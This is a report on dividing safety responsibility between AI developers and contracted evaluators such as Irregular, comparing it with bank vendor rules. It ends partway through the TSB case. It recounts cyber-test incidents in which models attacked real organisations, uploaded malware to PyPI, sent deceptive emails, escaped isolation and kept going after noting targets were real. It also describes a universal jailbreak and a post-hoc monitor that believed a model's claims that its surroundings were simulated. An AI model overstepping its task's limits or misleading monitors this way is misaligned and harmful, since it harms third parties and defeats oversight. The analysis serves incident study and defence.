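# Dividing safety responsibility between AI developers and contracted evaluation providers

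## What do contracted evaluators do, and why compare them with a bank's vendors?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do seriously harmful things, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models, known as developers, run many of these tests themselves before they release a model. They also bring in outside organisations, known as contracted evaluators, to run others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly rely on outside results when judging whether a model is safe to release.

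Safety tests sometimes cause damage themselves. In 2026, a fault in test environments run by the evaluation company Irregular let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta break into real organisations' systems. It is unsettled who is responsible for that damage. Banks have relied on outside suppliers for decades, and financial regulators have written detailed rules about who is responsible when a supplier fails, so those rules are an obvious place to look for guidance.

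### The capture-the-flag test

Evaluators usually measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, a format that human security specialists also use for training. The evaluator builds a set of machines for a fictional company, hides secret information (the "flag") on one of them, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the task is open-ended, meaning that nobody tells the model which method to use.

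Irregular gives the model a goal, some details of the environment and instructions for using tools such as a shell, the program through which a user types commands. The model has a limited number of interactions to succeed. The flag is usually a random string that the model could not guess, stored in a file or in a machine's memory. A run succeeds if the string appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's text, so no expert has to judge the result. Irregular grades its challenges from "strawman" tasks, which check only that the model can follow simple instructions, to "expert" tasks, which are meant to be difficult for even the best professionals. Some challenges test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Others require the model to explore a simulated network and combine several skills.

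Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the harder scenarios, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into the company's live production database. It had to survey the company's systems, find private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Its instructions named the target and gave the target's addresses inside the simulated network. A round of pre-release testing involves thousands of such simulations, on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete it.

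The score measures what the model can do. A safety evaluation, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term, measures how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm. A model that declined every request to hack would do well on a safety evaluation, but the developer would still not know whether it could hack.

### Why evaluators lower the safeguards

Developers add safeguards to their public models. The most important for hacking are classifiers, separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited material such as malware. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. Either safeguard can spoil a capability test, because a model stopped by a safeguard gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to report how many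 results were affected by refusals.

A model's underlying ability matters because safeguards can fail. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its specialists found a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern of attack that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A developer that had tested the model only with its safeguards in place would have had a poor idea of what an attacker gains by getting past them.

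The safeguards removed for evaluations vary. In the runs that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the models lacked the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. A "helpful-only" model has even weaker safeguards because its developer has trained it to answer any request, including harmful ones.

Without the filters, safety depends largely on containment, the measures that keep a model's actions inside the test environment. Anthropic wrote that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and added that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. The developer also knows least about a model at this stage, because the purpose of the test is to find out what the model can do.

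Cyber tests are harder to contain than most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Irregular put its incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But if the chance of an escape were 1 in 20,000 per run, and runs were independent, there would still be a 39% chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs.

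Irregular argues that sealing the environment completely can also make the result less useful, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it can be unrealistic. An open connection may therefore be deliberate, in which case someone has to decide to allow it and someone has to supervise it.

### The parts of an evaluation and who holds them

An outside evaluation that a developer buys has several parts that affect the result. OpenAI stresses the "harness" (the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model acts) and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) the model may use. In one AISI test, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding tool, so a developer may specify part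 of a test that someone else conducts.

The table lists the tests that Irregular ran, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have described them, alongside a July 2026 cyber test from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Part | What it includes | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The connection to the model and the level of its safeguards | The developer | The developers supplied the models; AISI switched off the cyber filters |
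| Prompt | The written task and its limits | Anthropic, for its own tests | AISI |
| Scenario | The fictional company, its name and the location of the flag | Irregular | AISI |
| Machines | The computers that serve as targets and workplace | Irregular | AISI |
| Network settings | What those computers can reach | Irregular's environment, about which Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other | AISI, which allowed internet access on purpose |
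| Monitoring | Watching for signs of trouble | Both the developer and Irregular | AISI |
| Transcripts | The record of the model's reasoning and actions | Anthropic searched 141,006 runs; Irregular reviewed its own logs | AISI |
| Written finding | The conclusion about the model | Irregular, with OpenAI approving publication of work on its models | AISI |

AISI controlled nearly everything in its own test, so it is fairly easy to tell who was responsible for a mistake. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic and Irregular split the work. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but whether that was true depended on how machines in Irregular's environment were configured. Both parties contributed to the error, and neither could have ruled it out by checking only its own part.

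Model access leaves the developer with more control than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, in which the evaluator can only send the model text and read its replies, from "grey-box" and "white-box" access, which open up some or all of the model's internal workings. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. The model then stays on the developer's servers and sends commands to the evaluator's machines, which carry them out. Every step of a break-in passes through a connection that the developer provides, so the developer could in principle watch the run or stop it. However, it may not have the records to do so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions that the company has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means the developer does not store what passes between the evaluator and the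 model. A developer that agrees to this has to rely on the evaluator's monitoring.

The developer and the evaluator also share control over the written findings. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published let evaluators use their results in research, but only after OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public.

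### Companies, nonprofits and government institutes

Irregular, one of several commercial firms in this business, sells testing to leading developers and builds the environments in which much of the testing happens. Gray Swan has a different emphasis. Its researchers write their own benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publish the results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which held 78 reports on individual models by late November 2026. Several of its benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand attack, so the safeguards have to stay on during those tests.

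Realistic test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of a third company, EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the firm for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, one in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, the firm would have to buy such flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each. One developer suggested that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet instead, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

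Nonprofit evaluators tend to concentrate on measuring and judging risk. METR, the best known, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Much of the value lies in the judgement. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by cheating. METR also investigates incidents, and an agreement with Anthropic gives METR eight weeks, extendable, to examine those in Irregular's environments, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. SecureBio, another nonprofit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The knowledge tested may be dangerous, but a model that only answers questions has no network to escape from, so a test like this raises few of the containment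 problems of a cyber exercise.

Government institutes have public money and their own staff. AISI lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and developers give it access to models before release. It builds and runs its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. AISI still had the same kind of failure in the July test, when models used the internet access it had given them to act against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. After tightening its controls, it resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

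These categories don't cleanly separate paid evaluators from unpaid ones. OpenAI offers payment or free use of its models to every outside assessor, including nonprofits, though some decline, and it says that no payment depends on the result. When a test does harm, responsibility depends more on who controlled the machines and the network than on whether the evaluator makes a profit.

### What banks and their regulators have to do with it

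A financial regulator is a public body with legal power over banks, insurers and similar firms. It licenses them, sets rules for how they operate, inspects them, and can fine them or withdraw their licences. In Britain the main ones are the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England and checks whether banks are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The United States divides the work among several agencies. Governments supervise banks this closely because much of the harm from a bank's failure falls on other people. Depositors cannot reach their money, employers cannot pay wages, and trouble can spread to other banks.

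Banks buy much of their technology from other companies. A bank may rent computing power from a cloud company, license the software that keeps its accounts and pay a specialist to process card transactions. Banks do this because a specialist spreads the cost of its systems over many customers and may offer better security than a small bank could build alone.

Suppose, though, that a careless software update at one of these vendors stops a bank's payments for a day. Customers who miss their rent as a result have a contract with the bank but not with the vendor, which they did not choose and could not inspect. The bank may have been tempted to pick the cheapest vendor because its customers would bear some of the losses from a failure. An inspector who visits only the bank will not find the fault, because the vendor does the work elsewhere. If outsourcing also transferred legal responsibility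 to the vendor, a bank could escape its duties by signing a contract.

Regulators responded with rules for what they call third-party risk management, which covers how a firm selects, contracts with, monitors and eventually leaves its vendors. The rules let a bank hand over the work, but it has to keep enough knowledge and control to answer for it.

Like a bank, a developer that uses a contracted evaluator depends on a vendor whose failure can harm outsiders. Those outsiders are, if anything, worse off in the AI case. A bank's customers at least chose the bank, but a company whose website a model attacks during a test may never have dealt with the developer or the evaluator, and may not know about the test.

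The comparison with a bank's vendors is imperfect. When a payment system fails, the vendor's own product is usually at fault, whereas in a cyber test the developer's model does the damage, running with fewer safeguards than the public version. A closer parallel is a bank that gives customer records to a vendor that then leaks them, because the bank created the risk by handing over sensitive data. This strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible. But an evaluator, unlike most payment processors, is supposed to tell its client unwelcome things, and a developer that supervised its evaluator as tightly as a bank supervises a vendor might weaken that independence.

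The two arrangements also differ legally, because a bank must satisfy its regulator, whereas outside testing of AI models still depends largely on the developers' consent. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. This affects how much time evaluators get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. If rules borrowed from banking were applied to this voluntary system, a developer that found them too burdensome could respond by commissioning fewer outside tests.

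## What went wrong in the tests that Irregular ran in 2026?

The fault in Irregular's test environments was discovered because of a separate failure at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents, reviewing 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. All three involved Irregular's environments. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Google later joined OpenAI and Meta in confirming similar incidents.

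### What the models did to real organisations

The models mostly used simple methods, such as trying weak passwords and collecting exposed credentials. The harm varied considerably between cases.

The most serious harm in Anthropic's July account occurred because a company that Irregular had invented as the target of an exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company on the internet and attacked that instead. It took credentials for the company's systems and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model noted in its reasoning that the system was real but continued anyway, and in two it argued that the real company must be part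 of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it was not targeting. Its exercise included a document with instructions for employees of the fictional company to install software that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious program under that software's name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The program stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the program, and the session ran out of time while the model was preparing another.

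An internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise because the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses for another target, broke into an unrelated company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

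The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model obtained credentials, gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. It had tried to abandon the task when it could not reach its target, but it had no way to end the run.

The other developers have published less. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had so far found no harm beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meta's then-unreleased Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in a website in early July, read information and altered the site's database. Google's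 Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

Some of these reports probably describe attacks on the same victim. Irregular wrote that the matching-name incident involved "a few" of its customers, so models from several competing developers may have broken into the same organisation. Irregular also wrote that the website was not widely known and lacked several common security practices. The published accounts do not name the victims or give a total, so readers cannot work out how many there were.

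### How the machines came to be online

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company's prompt wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, which probably made things worse. Cyber exercises often include realistic details, so a model that has been told it cannot reach the internet has a reason to treat a convincing company website as part of the exercise.

The models got online by different routes. In the matching-name incident, Claude's isolated workspace had a direct connection to the internet. The research model reached the internet through the target machines, which were online. Mythos 5 got access with credentials it found inside the exercise. A technician who checked only whether the model's own workspace could open a web page might have caught the direct connection but missed the other two routes.

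The companies have given several explanations for the open connections. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. OpenAI mentioned only a misconfiguration. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference on 3 November that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls. EconoTimes reported that he cited time pressure, which is plausible given Irregular's short turnarounds. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access.

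Who is to blame depends on which of these explanations is correct. If Irregular had agreed to seal the environment but failed to, the mistake was mainly Irregular's. But if its environments were usually online and nobody had clearly asked Irregular to seal these, Anthropic shares the blame, because it told its model something it had not confirmed. An outsider would need to see the written specification for the tests, if there was one, to know which happened. Irregular has since said that it plans a clearer process for documenting each challenge's set-up and agreeing it with customers, which suggests that the existing documents were ambiguous.

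### Who found the fault, and who told whom

The main dates come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular, press reports by Sabin and EconoTimes, and Martin (2026), *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's July account |
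| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 alters a real website's database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations, but can reach only two |
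| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models |
| Late July | Irregular tells the other affected developers, including Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its incident; Irregular declines to say whether other clients had the same problem |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its post-mortem |

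Irregular ran the machines, but its customer, Anthropic, found the fault. Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected anything, so they could not have raised the alarm.

Anthropic's normal checks were poorly suited to finding something this rare. It acknowledged in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally used automated review on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 10% of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the reviewing software would then have had to recognise it.

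The special search missed a case because the AI agent looking through the transcripts overlooked a batch that also had internet access. Anthropic found that batch in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. By then, the victim of the January break-in had gone about seven months without a warning from Anthropic.

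Google took much longer than the others to tell the public. It confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them and seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary. The company did contact the affected organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Irregular told all four developers in late July about what it regarded as one issue, and that each developer then decided for itself when to publish.

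### Which controls were missing

Anthropic acknowledged that several measures, on its own side and Irregular's, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The table lists those measures and others that follow from the later findings.

| Missing control | What happened instead | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Test every route to the internet before a run | The environments had open routes that neither company knew about | Irregular, which ran the machines; Anthropic could have asked for proof |
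| Check invented names against real ones, and repeat the check | Irregular's initial check missed a little-known domain | Irregular |
| Keep the intended target available | One target shut down after 24 hours, and in other runs the model had trouble reaching its target | Irregular |
| State what is off limits | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag | Anthropic in its prompt; Irregular in the scenario's instructions |
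| Give the model a way to stop | Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task and could not | Whichever company supplied the model's tools and instructions |
| Watch the model's actions live | Neither company stepped in during the break-ins | Anthropic, through its connection to the model; Irregular, from its logs |
| Watch network traffic live | Connections to real websites went unnoticed | Irregular |
| Review transcripts and network logs afterwards | Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts | Anthropic for transcripts; Irregular for network logs |
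| Agree the set-up in writing | Anthropic reported a misunderstanding about internet access | Both |

Irregular held more of these controls than Anthropic did, and only Irregular could have picked a different company name or kept the target machine running. But Anthropic might have caught the fault by asking for evidence that the environment was sealed or by watching what its model was doing. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to step in.

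Isolating the environments looks like a stronger protection than a clearer prompt. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which seems right because every break-in depended on the open connection. In July it also thought Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. It later tested something close to this on Mythos 5 by replaying the run and inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the top of a prompt may be hundreds of turns old by the time it matters. The experiment is an imperfect guide, though, because the model was already well into its attack when it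 saw the reminder, and a limit in place from the start might have led it to act differently. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Letting the model give up might have been more useful. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it could justify stopping. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target offline. The instruction would have been easy to add, and it addresses a problem common to several of the incidents, in which the model could not reach the system it was supposed to attack and went looking for another.

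Irregular argued that live monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test consist largely of permitted attacks. Existing tools flag most of the model's legitimate actions as suspicious, and the harmful actions usually came late in a run, after hundreds of turns. This argument is partly convincing for tests that are meant to have internet access. But a sealed environment should have almost no outside traffic apart from the connection to the model, so an alarm could flag any other outside connection without having to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

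Anthropic's tests of its newer monitors support using more than one kind. Live monitors that can block an action reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

The models' own behaviour also contributed. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a model act as its developers intend. In September, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run,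 the model had clearly labelled about 1% of it that way. Adding stronger evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. Telling it outright that it had reached the public internet did stop it from uploading the program by its original route.

An evaluator cannot train these tendencies out of a customer's model, so the developer is responsible for this part of the failure. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier published reports on its models, but its pre-release tests had not shown that they could be this severe. In a simulated version of the failed exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training reduces the risk, but a model that still acts this way in about 30% of such cases needs a sealed environment.

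### How Anthropic and Irregular explained the failure

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It connected this to blameless post-mortems, in which engineers ask how a system allowed a mistake without singling out a culprit. Anthropic was committing to repairs but not accepting sole blame, since the same account describes shortcomings on Irregular's side. At the end of August, Anthropic was more specific about its own shortcomings. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them only after asking evaluators to commit to a set of safety practices.

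Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight". It normally checks whether an invented company name belongs to a real company, and this time the check failed. It also said that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents".

Irregular's statement does not fit Anthropic's account, in which the three July incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name. Irregular may have been referring to the disclosures that came after Anthropic's, which would resolve part of the conflict. Its sentence mentions "subsequent public disclosures", and OpenAI's case also involved a matching name. But Irregular's post leaves out the PyPI upload and the scan of 9,000 addresses. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular traced most of the issues it had found to internet access controls, which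 is closer to what Anthropic described. All the cases involved an open internet connection, while the matching name explains only some of them. Replacing the name would have fixed one exercise and left the others connected to the internet.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also noticed that Irregular had offered three possible explanations for the matching name: its checks failed, the domain was too obscure to find, or someone registered the domain after the exercise was written. Irregular did not specify which applied. One of its remedies, checking names again before each run, directly addresses only the third.

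Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, found it confusing that Irregular presented log monitoring as an unsolved problem, since "this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Woodward also complained that the post gave no dates, named nobody in charge of the fixes and offered outsiders no way to check them. The criticism is mostly fair, but The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties had been told, and Irregular says in its post that it ensured they were.

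Irregular has also been reluctant to say how many clients the fault affected. When Martin asked on 7 August whether there were any beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details". Yet Irregular later said it had told all the relevant developers in late July, and Google was one of them. In its mid-August post, Irregular said it was publishing after public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until a month later. Irregular may have had to protect a client's confidence, but it could have said that there were further cases without naming anyone.

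Irregular quickly made at least one substantial change. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and would not restore it until it had a new process for containing them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and thought the field probably needed new best practices. Irregular had promised a white paper on such practices by early August, but by 3 November it had still not announced a publication date, according to EconoTimes.

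### Failures with other causes

A developer that ran every dangerous test itself, instead of using outside environments, would remove the chance of a misunderstanding between two companies. It would not prevent every incident, because other incidents in 2026 had different causes, and some happened inside the developers' own operations.

In AISI's failed test in July, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, so the failure did not involve a misconfiguration. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. The test began on 25 July, and AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond their task. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software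 project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, it used an access token that another developer's model had left in public view.

AISI did better than Irregular at noticing the problem. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published a technical report that month giving the number of events and when it detected them. An AISI spokesperson told The Record that its investigation had found no harm. Before resuming testing, AISI added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design.

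The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", was a true escape. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, which Toner (2026), a former member of its board, described as internal testing. The environment was meant to be isolated, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In Irregular's tests the connection was already open, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point because Anthropic's models had not "escaped" from anything. Checking the configuration before a run would probably not have revealed the flaw that OpenAI's models used, so a developer also needs monitoring. One expert quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's security team knew its models were exploiting Artifactory,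 a system for storing software, but did not add enough monitoring to detect further attempts.

Anthropic's in-house tests had problems too. After the July incidents, it checked its recent internal evaluations and found misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. On 9 October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, reported that Claude had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, which did not process them. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live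 internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Irregular had done for its own tests two months earlier.

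## Who answers when a bank's vendor fails?

When a vendor's mistake stops a bank's payments or exposes its customers' data, the regulator holds the bank responsible, as if the bank's own staff had done the work. This principle is called retained responsibility. The bank may still be able to recover money from the vendor.

### The rule in three rulebooks

The Federal Reserve and two other American regulators state in their 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* that a bank's use of a vendor "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. Their definition of a vendor relationship includes work by independent consultants, and a relationship can exist without a contract or payment. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would still be responsible if a nonprofit tested its model for free.

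In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs financial firms' technology risk and their technology vendors. Under Article 28, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, financial firms that buy technology services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their legal obligations. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, has addressed the case of a vendor that resists DORA's requirements because a separate EU cybersecurity law already covers it. It said that the vendor's status under the other law does not determine whether DORA applies, and that the financial firm cannot delegate its obligations. By the same reasoning, licensing evaluators would not relieve AI developers of responsibility.

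Britain's binding rule is in *SYSC 8 Outsourcing*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. A firm that outsources an important function "remains fully responsible for discharging all of its obligations". Its senior managers cannot delegate their responsibility to the vendor, and many firms must also keep enough expertise to supervise the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the other main regulator, sets out its expectations in more detail in *SS2/21*, which states that boards and senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". That wording is from an earlier version, which the regulator had revised by April 2026.

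These rules preserve duties that a firm already has. A bank must keep its payment services running, even when a vendor operates them. If a company has no legal duty to contain the models it tests, rules like these would not create one.

A vendor's failure doesn't automatically lead to a fine for the bank, either. Much depends on how carefully the bank chose and supervised the vendor. In the two cases that follow, regulators penalised banks for their own failings.

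### How TSB came to rely on Sabis

TSB is a British bank that Lloyds Banking Group split off in 2014. It had about 5.2 million customers and continued to rent its computer systems from Lloyds. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB and wanted to move it onto Sabadell's own banking platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together called Sabis, agreed to design, build and test a British version of the platform and then operate it. TSB would get services from 85 other companies through Sabis, which had no experience of managing British subcontractors.

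TSB planned backwards from a target date of November 2017, which it missed. It then announced that it would move in early 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. The bank moved over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Its data transferred successfully, but customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. The law firm Mishcon de Reya puts the total at 222,492 complaints and £32 million in compensation.

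One of the faults involved a test that TSB had agreed to cut back. The new platform ran two data centres at the same time so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, as they would run in normal use. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), Sabis proposed in the final weeks to test only one. TSB's IT staff agreed informally. They did not record the decision or refer it to anyone more senior, because they did not think it created a risk. After the move, errors in how the two centres were set up to work together interrupted customers' sessions on the app and website. The PRA concluded that the original test might have revealed some of these errors.

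TSB also had earlier reasons to doubt that Sabis was ready. Some services, including cash machines and the mobile app, had moved to the new platform before April, and each had run into problems. In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer reported that the bank still could not understand its full exposure to Sabis and its subcontractors. In February 2018 Sabis's system for managing its suppliers was still unfinished and did not comply with TSB's outsourcing policy.

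TSB's main assurance was a letter from Sabis dated 5 April 2018. Sabis wrote that it was confident about the platform, although some tests remained, and that three of its four most important suppliers had confirmed they were ready. Sabis had asked for those confirmations only the day before. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its right to a copy of the Lloyds system. Three of the four confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. TSB did not receive the confirmations directly at the time, and it did not check whether Sabis had examined them critically.

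The board's papers did not include the letter, but they included a 972-page memo recommending the move. In one paragraph of the memo, Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, wrote that he was satisfied Sabis's confirmation "can be relied upon". Outside consultants produced more than 40 reports during the project, and the bank's risk department and internal auditors both gave opinions on the move. But the PRA found that some of their reviews had a limited scope or came with qualifications, which nobody seems to have specifically discussed with the board.

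### Why the regulators fined TSB

In December 2022 the PRA fined TSB £18.9 million for breaking two of its general rules, which require firms to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organise their affairs responsibly. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) imposed a further £29.75 million. The fines totalled £48.65 million, and the Bank of England reported that they would have totalled £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling.

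Sabis had built the platform and proposed the reduced test, but the PRA's findings were about what TSB had done. TSB had not properly assessed whether Sabis could do the job, either at the start or after the early services had problems. It had accepted expressions of confidence when it needed facts about which tests were complete. It had also failed to make sure Sabis could handle a major outage. The PRA thought TSB had relied too heavily on Sabis because the two companies belonged to the same group.

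TSB had detailed contracts with Sabis, and the PRA acknowledged the effort involved in negotiating them. But the PRA still expected the bank's "actual oversight" to match the intent of the contracts.

### Why the PRA fined Abarca personally

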